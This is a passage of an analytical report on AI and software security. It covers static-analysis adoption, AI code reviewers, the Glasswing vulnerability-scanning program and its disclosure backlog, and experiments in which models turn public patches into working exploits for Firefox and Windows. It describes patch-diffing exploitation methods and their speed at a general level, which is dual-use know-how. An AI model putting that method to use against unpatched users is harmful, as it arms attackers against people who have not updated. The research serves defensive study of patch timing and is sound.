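*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google failed three times to make FindBugs, a bug-finding tool for Java, part of its programmers' routine. In 2006 the company began running FindBugs every night and showing the results on a dashboard, which few programmers visited. For a week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed.

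Google then showed the warnings during code review, as Facebook later did with Infer, but stopped in 2011. Better timing evidently did not make up for the false alarms, which had made programmers lose confidence in the tool, or for individual settings, which meant that colleagues saw different warnings for the same code.

Tricorder, the system that succeeded, limits false alarms to 10% of a tool's warnings. A warning counts as false if programmers choose not to act on it, even if it is correct. By January 2018, Tricorder was analyzing about 50,000 changes a day. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, while programmers and reviewers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day.

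Google also surveyed programmers about warnings at different stages. The programmers considered 74% of the problems flagged while they were building their code to be real, but only 21% of those flagged in code already in the shared codebase. Sadowski and colleagues attribute the difference to a "survivor effect", in which testing and review have already removed most of the serious bugs. This strengthens the suspicion that Facebook's nightly list contained less important bugs.

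The survivor effect is probably weaker for security flaws, because ordinary tests and users seldom reveal a mistake like the photo viewer's missing length check. An old warning about such a flaw can matter as much as a new one, but programmers used to ignoring old warnings may ignore it too.

Google cleaned up old code before making a new check compulsory. Its engineers generated a fix for every existing instance of the mistake the check catches and sent each fix to the team that owned the code. The teams eventually approved all of them, and only 2% of the programmers Google surveyed about the fixes responded negatively. Approving a finished fix is much less work than investigating a warning. AI agents can now write fixes for more complicated flaws, which should make late warnings easier to act on, although some of those fixes will pass every automatic test and still be wrong.

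### Whether late bugs cost more to fix

People who favor early checking often say that a bug costs many times more to fix after release. In one popular version, an error that costs 1 unit to fix during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Bossavit's *Rubric* traces these figures to course notes from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", a training program for IBM's employees. Any project data behind the figures must date from 1981 or earlier, and nobody has shown that such data existed.

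The general claim has somewhat better support than those particular figures. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) identified nine sources with real project data, but nearly every citation they followed led back to a 1981 book about projects from the 1970s or to related work. They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had recorded when they introduced and removed each defect and how long they spent on the work.

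The median time to deal with a coding error was 10 minutes during code review, 13 minutes during testing of the whole system and 16 minutes during acceptance testing with users. Mistakes in the requirements, the description of what a program should do, took 13 minutes at the first review and 24 minutes in system testing. The slowest tenth of these mistakes took at least 42 and 126 minutes, respectively. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant, and all were far smaller than the 40-fold or 100-fold increases before delivery that older work had reported.

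But the records stop before delivery, so they can't show what a bug costs after release. The projects were also fairly small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months, and all of them used a disciplined method called the Team Software Process. Hillel Wayne reviewed this research in the newsletter Computer Things in 2021 and tentatively concluded that some bugs do cost more when found late, particularly design mistakes.

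For security, how long users wait for a fix may matter more than how long the programmer spends on it. Facebook could update its website several times a day, but it released new versions of its phone apps weekly, and some people didn't download them. The argument for early scanning doesn't depend on the claim that late fixes take programmers 100 times as long.

### How programmers respond to AI reviewers

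Many projects now use AI reviewers that comment on changes much as Infer did. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit, which is among the most popular, in 239 open-source projects up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. They rejected about 36% of the comments on functional defects as invalid, a category that includes false alarms and repetition. The acceptance rate was rising, though.

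These figures cover only comments that received a reply, which were about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments on specific lines. Programmers might fix a problem or ignore a bad comment without replying, so the acceptance rate for all comments could be higher or lower.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers in 300 open-source projects. Programmers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from humans and 16.6% of those from AI. Between 85% and 87% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment. Human reviewers have an advantage that doesn't depend on the quality of their suggestions, because they can often withhold approval until the programmer responds. They also made fewer suggestions and may have kept them for problems they thought important.

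Companies have reported higher rates. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a system at the appliance maker Beko where 73.8% of automated comments were resolved. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a rate near 40% for Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against the company's written guidelines. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) is the only one of these systems built specifically for security, and developers accepted more than 70% of its comments during a one-week trial.

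| AI reviewer | Where | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 239 open-source projects | Developer accepted the comment, among comments with replies | 36.4% |
| 16 AI reviewers | 300 open-source projects | Suggested code entered the codebase | 16.6% |
| AutoCommenter | Google | Comment resolved | About 40% |
| Automated reviewer | Beko | Comment resolved | 73.8% |
| iCodeReviewer | Two production lines, one week | Developer accepted the comment | Over 70% |

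These rates are hard to compare because they use different measures. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* points out that a programmer can mark a comment as resolved without repairing anything. In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues consider even the fix rate an imperfect measure of a tool's quality. Also, most of the comments concern ordinary bugs or style, so the table gives little evidence of how often programmers act on a correct warning about a security flaw.

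The fix rate matters as much as the detection rate. Suppose an AI reviewer spots 80% of new flaws, and programmers fix 70% of the flaws it reports. Together they keep only 56% of new flaws out of the code. By the halving formula used earlier, the number of flaws would take about nine years to halve, compared with four years if programmers fixed everything the reviewer found.

### The load on Linux maintainers

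Human reviewers are the main bottleneck in Linux kernel development, where people submit thousands of patches (proposed changes) a week, according to Wu and colleagues. Sashiko, the AI system that in a test found about half of the bugs human reviewers had missed, has relieved these reviewers of some work but also given them more to read.

Andrew Morton, a senior kernel developer, wants to make Sashiko a mandatory part of reviewing changes to memory management. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, Morton pointed out that about 60% of Sashiko's reviews identified actual bugs. Stoakes objected that this figure counts whole reviews, which can contain several comments. If every review had three comments, for example, the 60% figure could mean that only one comment in five was right.

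Other kernel developers also disagree. pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, reported that most developers he had asked found the false-alarm rate acceptable. Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his own patch sets, including a few small bugs. A month later, Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, complained of "useless noise" and misleading comments, and objected to the bot adding a formal statement meant to come from a human reviewer. In July, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, sided with the people using AI tools, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*.

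Some of the disagreement is about who should read the reports. Pbonzini thought they weren't ready for maintainers but were useful to whoever wrote a complicated change, who could deal with them before involving a maintainer. Gushchin had planned to let each part of the kernel project choose whether to receive reviews by email and whether to send them only to the change's author. Sending them to the author would give most of the checking to the person who knows the change best, as Facebook did with Infer.

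AI-written patches also add to the maintainers' work. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer gave up the role because poor AI-written patches wasted too much time. An AI reviewer might reduce that load if submitters had to answer its comments before a human looked at the patch.

The computing also costs money. Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch "Sashiko" For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026) shows a review of a single patch that took in about 1.8 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. If that is typical, reviewing thousands of patches a week would use several billion tokens. Google pays for this computing, but few volunteer projects have such a sponsor.

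Companies also have to consider their programmers' time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes trials at Meta to make sure that AI-suggested fixes didn't slow down code review. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports that eight expert developers at the company had mixed views of AI reviews and judged some comments irrelevant or completely wrong.

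### A flaw that never reached a release

In 2024 Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind, found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine, before the flaw reached an official release. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, along with the programmers' descriptions of them, and asked it to search the current code for related problems that the changes might not have fixed (Google Project Zero, 2024).

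The agent found a flaw that let SQLite write outside the memory set aside for some data, and produced an input that made the program fail. The team reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. Official versions did not contain the flaw, so their users needed no update and attackers could not use the public fix to target them.

The flaw was only loosely related to the change that started the search, so an agent restricted to the changed lines would probably have missed it. Existing fuzzers had missed it because their setups left out the relevant part of SQLite or used an older version. The team then ran a fuzzer on that part for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw.

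One success doesn't show how often such searches work. The team called its results highly experimental and thought at the time that a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably be at least as effective. The flaw was also less dangerous than SQLite's wide use might suggest. Google Project Zero noted in its bug report that the affected component is on by default only in SQLite's command-line program, not in the library that other software uses.

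### Limits of checking each change

A check during review has to finish while the programmer is still working on the change. Facebook wanted Infer to take no more than 15 to 20 minutes on average, but scanning a whole app could take over an hour. Google used fairly simple checks, and in 2018 it had no system for analyzing its entire two-billion-line codebase as a single program.

AI agents that search whole programs can take much longer and cost more. At CRSBench's price of about $17 per attempt, one search for each of Google's 50,000 daily changes in 2018 would cost $850,000 a day. It would be more practical to run a quick AI review of each change and a long search of the whole program before each release.

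Some flaws can escape both. CSET notes that certain logic errors appear only when a program interacts with other systems. Suppose a login service and a payment service each assume that the other checks a customer's identity. Each might look correct to a reviewer who sees only that service's code. A company that makes both services can test them together before release, but it can't test every combination that its customers will build.

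In open-source projects, attackers can scan proposed changes too. They can also search public reviews for correct warnings that the programmers dismissed, then wait for the flawed code to reach users.

Public reviews can expose flaws in released software, since Sashiko sometimes reports older bugs near the change under review. According to LWN's *Exelbierd*, most Sashiko reviews contain no such reports, but those that do often contain several. If a report of a serious flaw appears on a public mailing list, attackers can learn about it before a fix exists. Maintainers could avoid this by having the AI send reports about old code privately, as a researcher would under coordinated disclosure.

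## What happened when AI scanned released software

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a limited release in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a program in which partners used the model to search their own products and important open-source code for flaws. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations got access at launch, IBM joined in May, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

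Partners could also scan unreleased code, but flaws they caught there would seldom have received a CVE. The program's public records therefore mostly cover software people already use.

### Comparing firms with and without the model

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a November 2026 paper by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, treats the launch as a natural experiment because it gave some firms access and not others. Mosk counted the flaws disclosed each month in the products of 13 firms with access (the launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms without it. None of the 267 could join later, because Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025. Many of the Chinese firms make the same kinds of product as the Glasswing firms, such as phones, routers and operating systems.

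Mosk used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of access, because disclosures at the Glasswing firms might have risen without it. He compared the proportional change in those firms' disclosures, from the six months before the launch to the six months after, with the change at the Chinese firms over the same period. Any extra growth at the Glasswing firms is the estimated effect.

The method works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the program. Nobody can observe that directly, but Mosk found no clear divergence between the groups in the months before Glasswing firms got the model. When he tested the method with a launch date one year too early, it correctly showed no effect. He also found no sign that China had tightened its rules on disclosing flaws, which would have made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison.

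### More flaws, including serious ones

Access to the model raised disclosures by about 120%, or roughly 36 more flaws per firm per month. This estimate gives every firm's percentage change equal weight, although the largest firms' disclosures grew the most. A calculation that gives more weight to firms with many flaws suggests that access roughly tripled disclosures. In the raw data, the average Glasswing firm went from 29 disclosures a month to 116.

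The monthly averages vary greatly between firms:

| Firm | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| IBM (access from May) | 48 | 49 | 244 |
| Apple | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle (not a launch partner) | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Tenda (Chinese) | 42 | 49 | 30 |
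| Huawei (Chinese) | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Oracle's increase shows why it is hard to separate this model's effect from other causes. Oracle may have gained access in June, but Anthropic didn't name the organizations it added then. Mosk therefore compared Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms only until the end of May. That comparison gives an increase of about 40%, and the evidence for it is weaker. But it covers only the first two months, when the gap between Glasswing and Chinese firms was also smaller than it later became.

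Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's publicly available models, including Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February onward, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. That estimate may be too low, because partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. Still, some of the 120% probably comes from Western firms' access to other AI tools that Chinese firms lacked.

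The clearest evidence that Mythos Preview itself mattered is that the number of flaws found by firms' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32. These internal finds account for about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders tripled, mostly because of people who were not credited with any flaw in 2024. Outsiders did not have Mythos Preview, so public AI models may explain some of that rise.

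Experienced outside researchers who had specialized in Glasswing firms' products seem to have shifted to other firms' products after the launch. Compared with researchers who had worked on other code, they reported 57% fewer flaws in Glasswing firms' products and about two and a half times as many in those of other non-Chinese firms. Part of the drop may continue an earlier trend. But if the shift is real, firms without the model also benefited, because skilled researchers spent more time searching their code.

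Many of the new flaws were serious. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a password roughly doubled. Disclosures of flaws such as missing permission checks, which no automatic test can confirm and fuzzers tend to miss, rose about as much as those of memory errors, which a crash can confirm.

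Another possible explanation, that the firms were publishing old reports they had been slow to deal with, seems unlikely. Old reports would have lengthened the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw, but it fell from 75 days to 22. The 22 days don't show how quickly firms fixed the flaws, because a firm that finds a flaw itself may wait until the fix is ready before reserving a number.

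Mosk measured fixing speed separately. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' discoveries to software makers, records when it reports each flaw. Glasswing firms showed no slowdown in fixing these flaws relative to other makers, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source programs for users, still took a median of one day to ship a fix for a disclosed Glasswing flaw.

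### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

After the launch, attackers exploited a smaller share of the flaws that Glasswing firms disclosed, but the number they exploited did not change. Mosk used two catalogs of flaws known to have been exploited, one from CISA and one from the security company VulnCheck. The catalogs record when an attack became publicly known, which may be long after it began.

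| Measure for Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month of disclosure | Fell by about two thirds | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Fell by about two thirds |
| Share already under attack when disclosed | Fell by about 70% | Fell by about 60% |
| Number exploited within three months | Too few cases to compare reliably | No clear change |

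The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit fell mostly because firms disclosed more flaws. Suppose a group of firms discloses 300 flaws a month, and attackers exploit six of them, or 2%. AI then helps the firms find and disclose another 200 that no attacker is using. If attackers still exploit six, the share drops to 1.2%, but users face as many attacks as before. In the actual data, Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch, while total disclosures rose by at least two thirds.

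When scanning adds many flaws to the total, the zero-day share almost automatically falls, even if attackers use just as many zero-days as before. This is because firms learn about many zero-days when somebody notices an attack, while scanning finds flaws without anyone noticing an attack.

Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established, partly because only 13 firms had access. Exploited flaws are also rare. In the main comparison window, attackers exploited 59 flaws from Glasswing firms within three months of disclosure and only eight from Chinese firms. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also takes much longer to appear. For exploited flaws disclosed before the launch, the median time from disclosure to the first evidence of an attack was 175 days for Chinese products and zero days for Glasswing firms' products, so a window of one or three months misses most attacks on the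 Chinese products.

The study also doesn't show that defenders fixed flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and used. If they had done so on a large scale, the number of zero-days in Glasswing products should eventually fall. The number did not change measurably, but with only about four a month, even a large drop would be hard to detect in six months. Any benefit would also take time to appear, because before the launch attackers had already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September.

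In Rescorla's model, publishing fixes can do more harm than leaving flaws alone, because attackers go after people who haven't installed the fixes. But disclosing so many extra flaws did not noticeably increase attacks, even though the flaws appeared to be as serious as earlier ones. A public system that predicts which flaws attackers will use rated them about as dangerous, and the number with public exploit code rose roughly in line with disclosures. However, the data can rule out only a doubling of attacks on Glasswing products, so a moderate rise is possible, and attackers may use some of these flaws more than three months after disclosure.

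VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) separately counted 442 CVEs that Anthropic had found, only two of which attackers had used. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that defenders published fixes before attackers would have used the flaws. The count alone can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows what attackers would have found without the program.

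### Attackers did not have the model

None of these results shows how defenders fare against equally capable attackers. On ExploitBench, which measures how many attack goals a model achieves against known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, the best public American model in the comparison scored 40.7, and a leading Chinese model scored 21.4. So during the first months of the program, defenders at the Glasswing firms could find flaws that attackers using public models probably could not.

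Attackers with an equally good model could have searched the same products at the same time and turned more of the fixes into exploits before users installed them. The study is evidence that post-release scanning can work when defenders have a head start with better tools. Mosk expects the outcome to depend on the two sides' relative capabilities once attackers have comparable models.

He also did not observe when users installed the fixes, so a disclosed flaw counts the same in his data whether every user has the fix or almost none do.

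### The flaws waiting for a fix

The disclosed flaws are only a fraction of those partners found. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, the company and its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, most of which were still secret. By comparison, Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms, including those of less serious flaws.

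Later totals were much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic surveyed only some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times as great. Many of these flaws will never receive a CVE, especially those in services that companies run on their own computers, so comparing the 129,000 with the number of CVEs would exaggerate the backlog. The number of these flaws that partners have fixed is not public.

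The best public record is Anthropic's ledger of flaws in the open-source projects it scans itself. Each entry begins as a hash, a digital fingerprint of the report that reveals nothing useful to attackers. Once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can check that it matches the hash. Before the ledger had many published reports, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking people to trust it and that almost none of the flaws had a patch.

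Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates on its public dashboard in early November. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserved the equivalent figures from May.

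| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the program was adding work to an already overloaded system. Several maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

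By November, the first explanation no longer applied to the early reports. Even if all 629 known patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have no known patch more than five months later. Some may have been duplicates, and maintainers may have decided others weren't worth fixing, but the backlog is too large for late paperwork to be the main cause.

Other accounts give a lower number of fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cited VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the 217 are among the 629 on the dashboard. The dashboard's count is higher because it includes every flaw for which Anthropic knows a patch has come out, even if the maintainer never replied. The 629 is therefore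 the better estimate of how many flaws have a fix.

VulnCheck also noted that between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings while the number marked fixed rose by only 15. This comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because many of the findings were unchecked candidates that no maintainer had received. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and, as Cornelißen points out, advertised its own products at the end of its article. Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws, so it also has an interest in how people see the results.

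Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic's own models had found more than once, whereas VulnCheck interpreted the roughly 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as evidence that others were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Better evidence of rediscovery comes from cases where VulnCheck found that a patch had come out before Anthropic reported the flaw, and from an OpenSSL flaw that the security firm AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. If other defenders are finding flaws from the backlog, attackers may be able to find some of them too.

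### How fixing can stay fast while the backlog grows

Mosk's result that fixing did not slow down is compatible with the backlog, because he could measure the time to a fix only for flaws that firms had fixed and disclosed. Suppose a company's new model finds 1,000 flaws in a month, and its engineers have time to fix only 200. If they fix each of those within three weeks, the company will look as quick as ever, even though 800 flaws are waiting. Some of the flaws Mosk tracked also came from outsiders, who commonly publish after a fixed period, so a company may fix those first and leave its own discoveries for later.

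The records also cover different organizations. Glasswing firms have large security teams they can assign to fix their own products. Microsoft averaged 592 disclosures a month from June to September. Krebs on Security, in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026), reported that the company then fixed over 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft attributes the volume to language models. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who can't increase their output that much when an outsider's AI finds more flaws.

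Other figures from Anthropic also suggest that patching depends partly on who owns the code. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. By the end of that period, Anthropic knew of only 97 patches for the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives another example of a company fixing many flaws in its own systems.

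The quality of reports may matter too. Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning effort that has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits checking every finding and including reproducible evidence. He sent an average of eight reports per project, about the same as Anthropic's 7.5, so the number of reports per project does not explain the difference. But he chose which projects to scan, his figures are self-reported, and some maintainers may also be receiving reports from many other scanners.

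Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can report flaws. In October it launched a service that lets projects choose to receive reports that no person has reviewed, as Kovacs (2026) describes in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers get these warnings sooner, but they have to work out which ones are wrong.

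Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for using its models to secure open-source software, on top of $4 million in earlier donations to open-source security organizations. Credits can pay for AI to check reports and write fixes, but somebody who understands the project still has to decide whether a fix is safe, and credits can't pay for a maintainer's time.

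A flaw that has been waiting for a fix since May is as easy to exploit as it was before Mythos Preview found it, and attackers may have obtained better models since then. Anthropic predicted in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. It also plans to shorten its disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days in January 2027. This may lead some makers to fix flaws faster, but details of flaws could become public before maintainers who are already behind have fixed them.

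### Firefox

Mozilla's experience with Firefox shows how well post-release scanning can go when a software maker has the people to act on the results. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, according to Anthropic. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The scans were only a few months apart, so most of the 271 flaws were probably already in the code when Mozilla scanned it with the older model.

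This resembles the earlier example where a new model finds most of the flaws the previous one missed. Mozilla could not have avoided the problem by scanning with Opus 4.6 before each release, because that model evidently could not find most of these flaws. But Mozilla's developers knew the code, controlled when the fixes would come out, and could deliver all 271 in one new version, so users had to install only one update.

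Because Firefox is open source, releasing so many fixes at once also showed attackers many flaws they could use against people who had not yet installed Firefox 150. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 271 flaws had reached users.

### curl

curl's developers have had a more mixed experience. In May 2026, Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, announced that the model had found just one. It had listed five "confirmed" flaws, but after hours of checking, curl's team accepted only one as a vulnerability, and a minor one. People had searched curl's code intensively for years, so this could have meant that there was little left to find.

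But many flaws remained. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the announcement led to a community effort to search curl, and that curl's next release fixed the 18 flaws described earlier, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. The most capable model available had found one flaw in code where other people and tools found 18 within weeks, so a scan by the best model is weak evidence that code is safe.

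curl later joined Anthropic's service for unreviewed reports. Two descriptions of the results sound contradictory. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that 41 of 45 findings identified real problems. VulnCheck reports that of 34 published findings, curl's team rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Both can be true, because a report can describe a real bug that gives an attacker no way to do harm. The AI was good at finding mistakes but much worse at judging which of them mattered for security.

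Overrating flaws seems to be a wider problem. Cornelißen cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers who can't trust the ratings have to investigate every report before they know which to fix first.

Eleven of the 45 findings were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. He explained that AI tends to find problems no user has run into, which often makes them less important. He was glad to have the bugs reported, but thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

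In October, curl's developers changed how they handle reports because of what they called an "avalanche" from all sources. They now accept reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, which anyone can read before there is a fix. Those flaws lose much of the protection of coordinated disclosure, but more people can help fix them, and the few developers who handle private reports can concentrate on serious flaws. A flaw that looks minor in a public report could still turn out to be useful to an attacker, perhaps in combination with another.

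## Experiments and field reports on turning patches into exploits

An attacker who compares the photo viewer before and after its fix will notice the new length check and can guess that a file with a false length might break the old version. This is much easier than searching the whole program, because the attacker only has to work out what the changed lines are for. Across 682 open-source projects, the median security fix changed only seven lines, compared with 16 for other bug fixes.

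Skilled attackers used to turn patches into exploits by hand, which was slow enough to give users some time to update. If AI can do it in hours, users lose that time.

### The first automated attempt

In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of the work of turning a patch into an exploit. They compared five Microsoft programs before and after each was patched for a serious flaw. Many patches add a check that rejects dangerous input. Their system found the new check, calculated an input that would fail it, and ran that input on the old version to see whether it did harm. It succeeded on all five programs, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds.

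Brumley and colleagues used "exploit" broadly, for any input that broke a safety rule they had set, even if it only crashed the program. In at least two of the five cases, the first result was a crash, and taking control required launching the attack repeatedly. Errata Security objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that the system automated only one of the many steps toward a working exploit, and only in certain cases. The system couldn't handle a fix that added no check, such as one that only set aside more memory. It also needed three methods, none of which worked on all five programs.

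The paper mainly warned about how companies distribute updates. It took about 24 hours for 80% of the computers that check Windows Update for a patch to do so. An attacker who received a patch early and turned it into an exploit within minutes could attack the remaining computers before they had a chance to download it. Brumley and colleagues concluded that "those who have received a patch should be considered armed with an exploit". In 2008 this was more a cautious assumption than a description of what attackers could do, because somebody still had to turn most of the paper's results into reliable attacks.

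### Fixes that are public before the release

In open-source projects, attackers can study a fix in the public code before the update is released. Among 3,094 CVEs published from 2005 to 2016, developers had added the fix to the code before public disclosure in nearly 70% of cases, and more than a week before in over half. Many projects save up fixes for a periodic release and announce the flaws shortly afterward. Developers had a fix ready by disclosure for 88% of serious flaws and 59% of minor ones, but the fixes were public for about as long beforehand in both groups. Attackers' real head start may have been a little shorter, because each fix is dated to the day a programmer recorded it, and some projects may have kept fixes private for a while after that.

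Attackers in those years would have had trouble picking out security fixes. Only about 6% of bug fixes were for security, and one program trained to recognize them from programmers' descriptions was not accurate enough to use. An AI model can read both the changed code and the description, so security fixes are probably no longer hard to pick out.

An estimated 7% of the fixes were also incomplete, and developers typically took six months to remove the rest of the flaw, so even updated machines could be open to an attacker who studied the fix.

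### Anthropic's test on Firefox

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (June 2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues tested how far Anthropic's models could get in turning a patch into a working exploit. They started with 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, because attackers most often get into a browser through this part.

The models received the public code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the engine from before and after the fix. They had no internet access and did not see Mozilla's private bug reports. The researchers also removed the test Mozilla's developers had written for the fix, because it might have revealed too much. A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old version but not the new one. An exploit had to read a secret from a file the engine should not have been able to access.

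The second half of the experiment covered 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.8, the best publicly available model in the test.

| Software | Patches | Proofs of concept, Opus 4.8 | Proofs of concept, Mythos Preview | Exploits, Opus 4.8 | Exploits, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | 18 | 11 | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| Windows kernel | 21 | 15 | 18 | 0 | 8 |

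On Firefox, Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in about 12 minutes and its first exploit in just under an hour. The slowest of its eight exploits took roughly 12 hours. Mozilla's fixes had been in the public code for a median of 19 days before they shipped in a release. An attacker with this model could therefore have had a working exploit about 18 days before users could install the fix.

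Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to apply them. Xiao and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. If the gap is too wide in Firefox, it is probably too wide in most other software.

The models had improved quickly. Opus 4.5 turned two of the 18 patches into proofs of concept, while Opus 4.8 turned 11. Public models could already work out what most of the patches had fixed. Mythos Preview had a larger advantage in turning a crash into control of the program.

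### The same test on Windows

Microsoft ships most Windows fixes once a month and doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the old and new binaries, an automatic reconstruction of the old code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw. All the flaws dated from after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

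Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200 in model fees. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Each let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine.

Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the Firefox flaws and 38% of the Windows ones, so its success rate was not much lower without source code. The two tests involved different flaws and goals, so comparing them can't establish exactly how much protection closed source gives, but that protection was clearly not enough to keep a patch from being useful to an attacker.

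Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview made proofs of concept for 13 of them. That doesn't prove the ratings wrong, because a proof of concept may only crash the machine. But the model built a full exploit for one flaw rated "unlikely". A company that postpones patches because of such ratings is relying on a judgment about what human attackers would find worth the effort.

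### What the experiment leaves out

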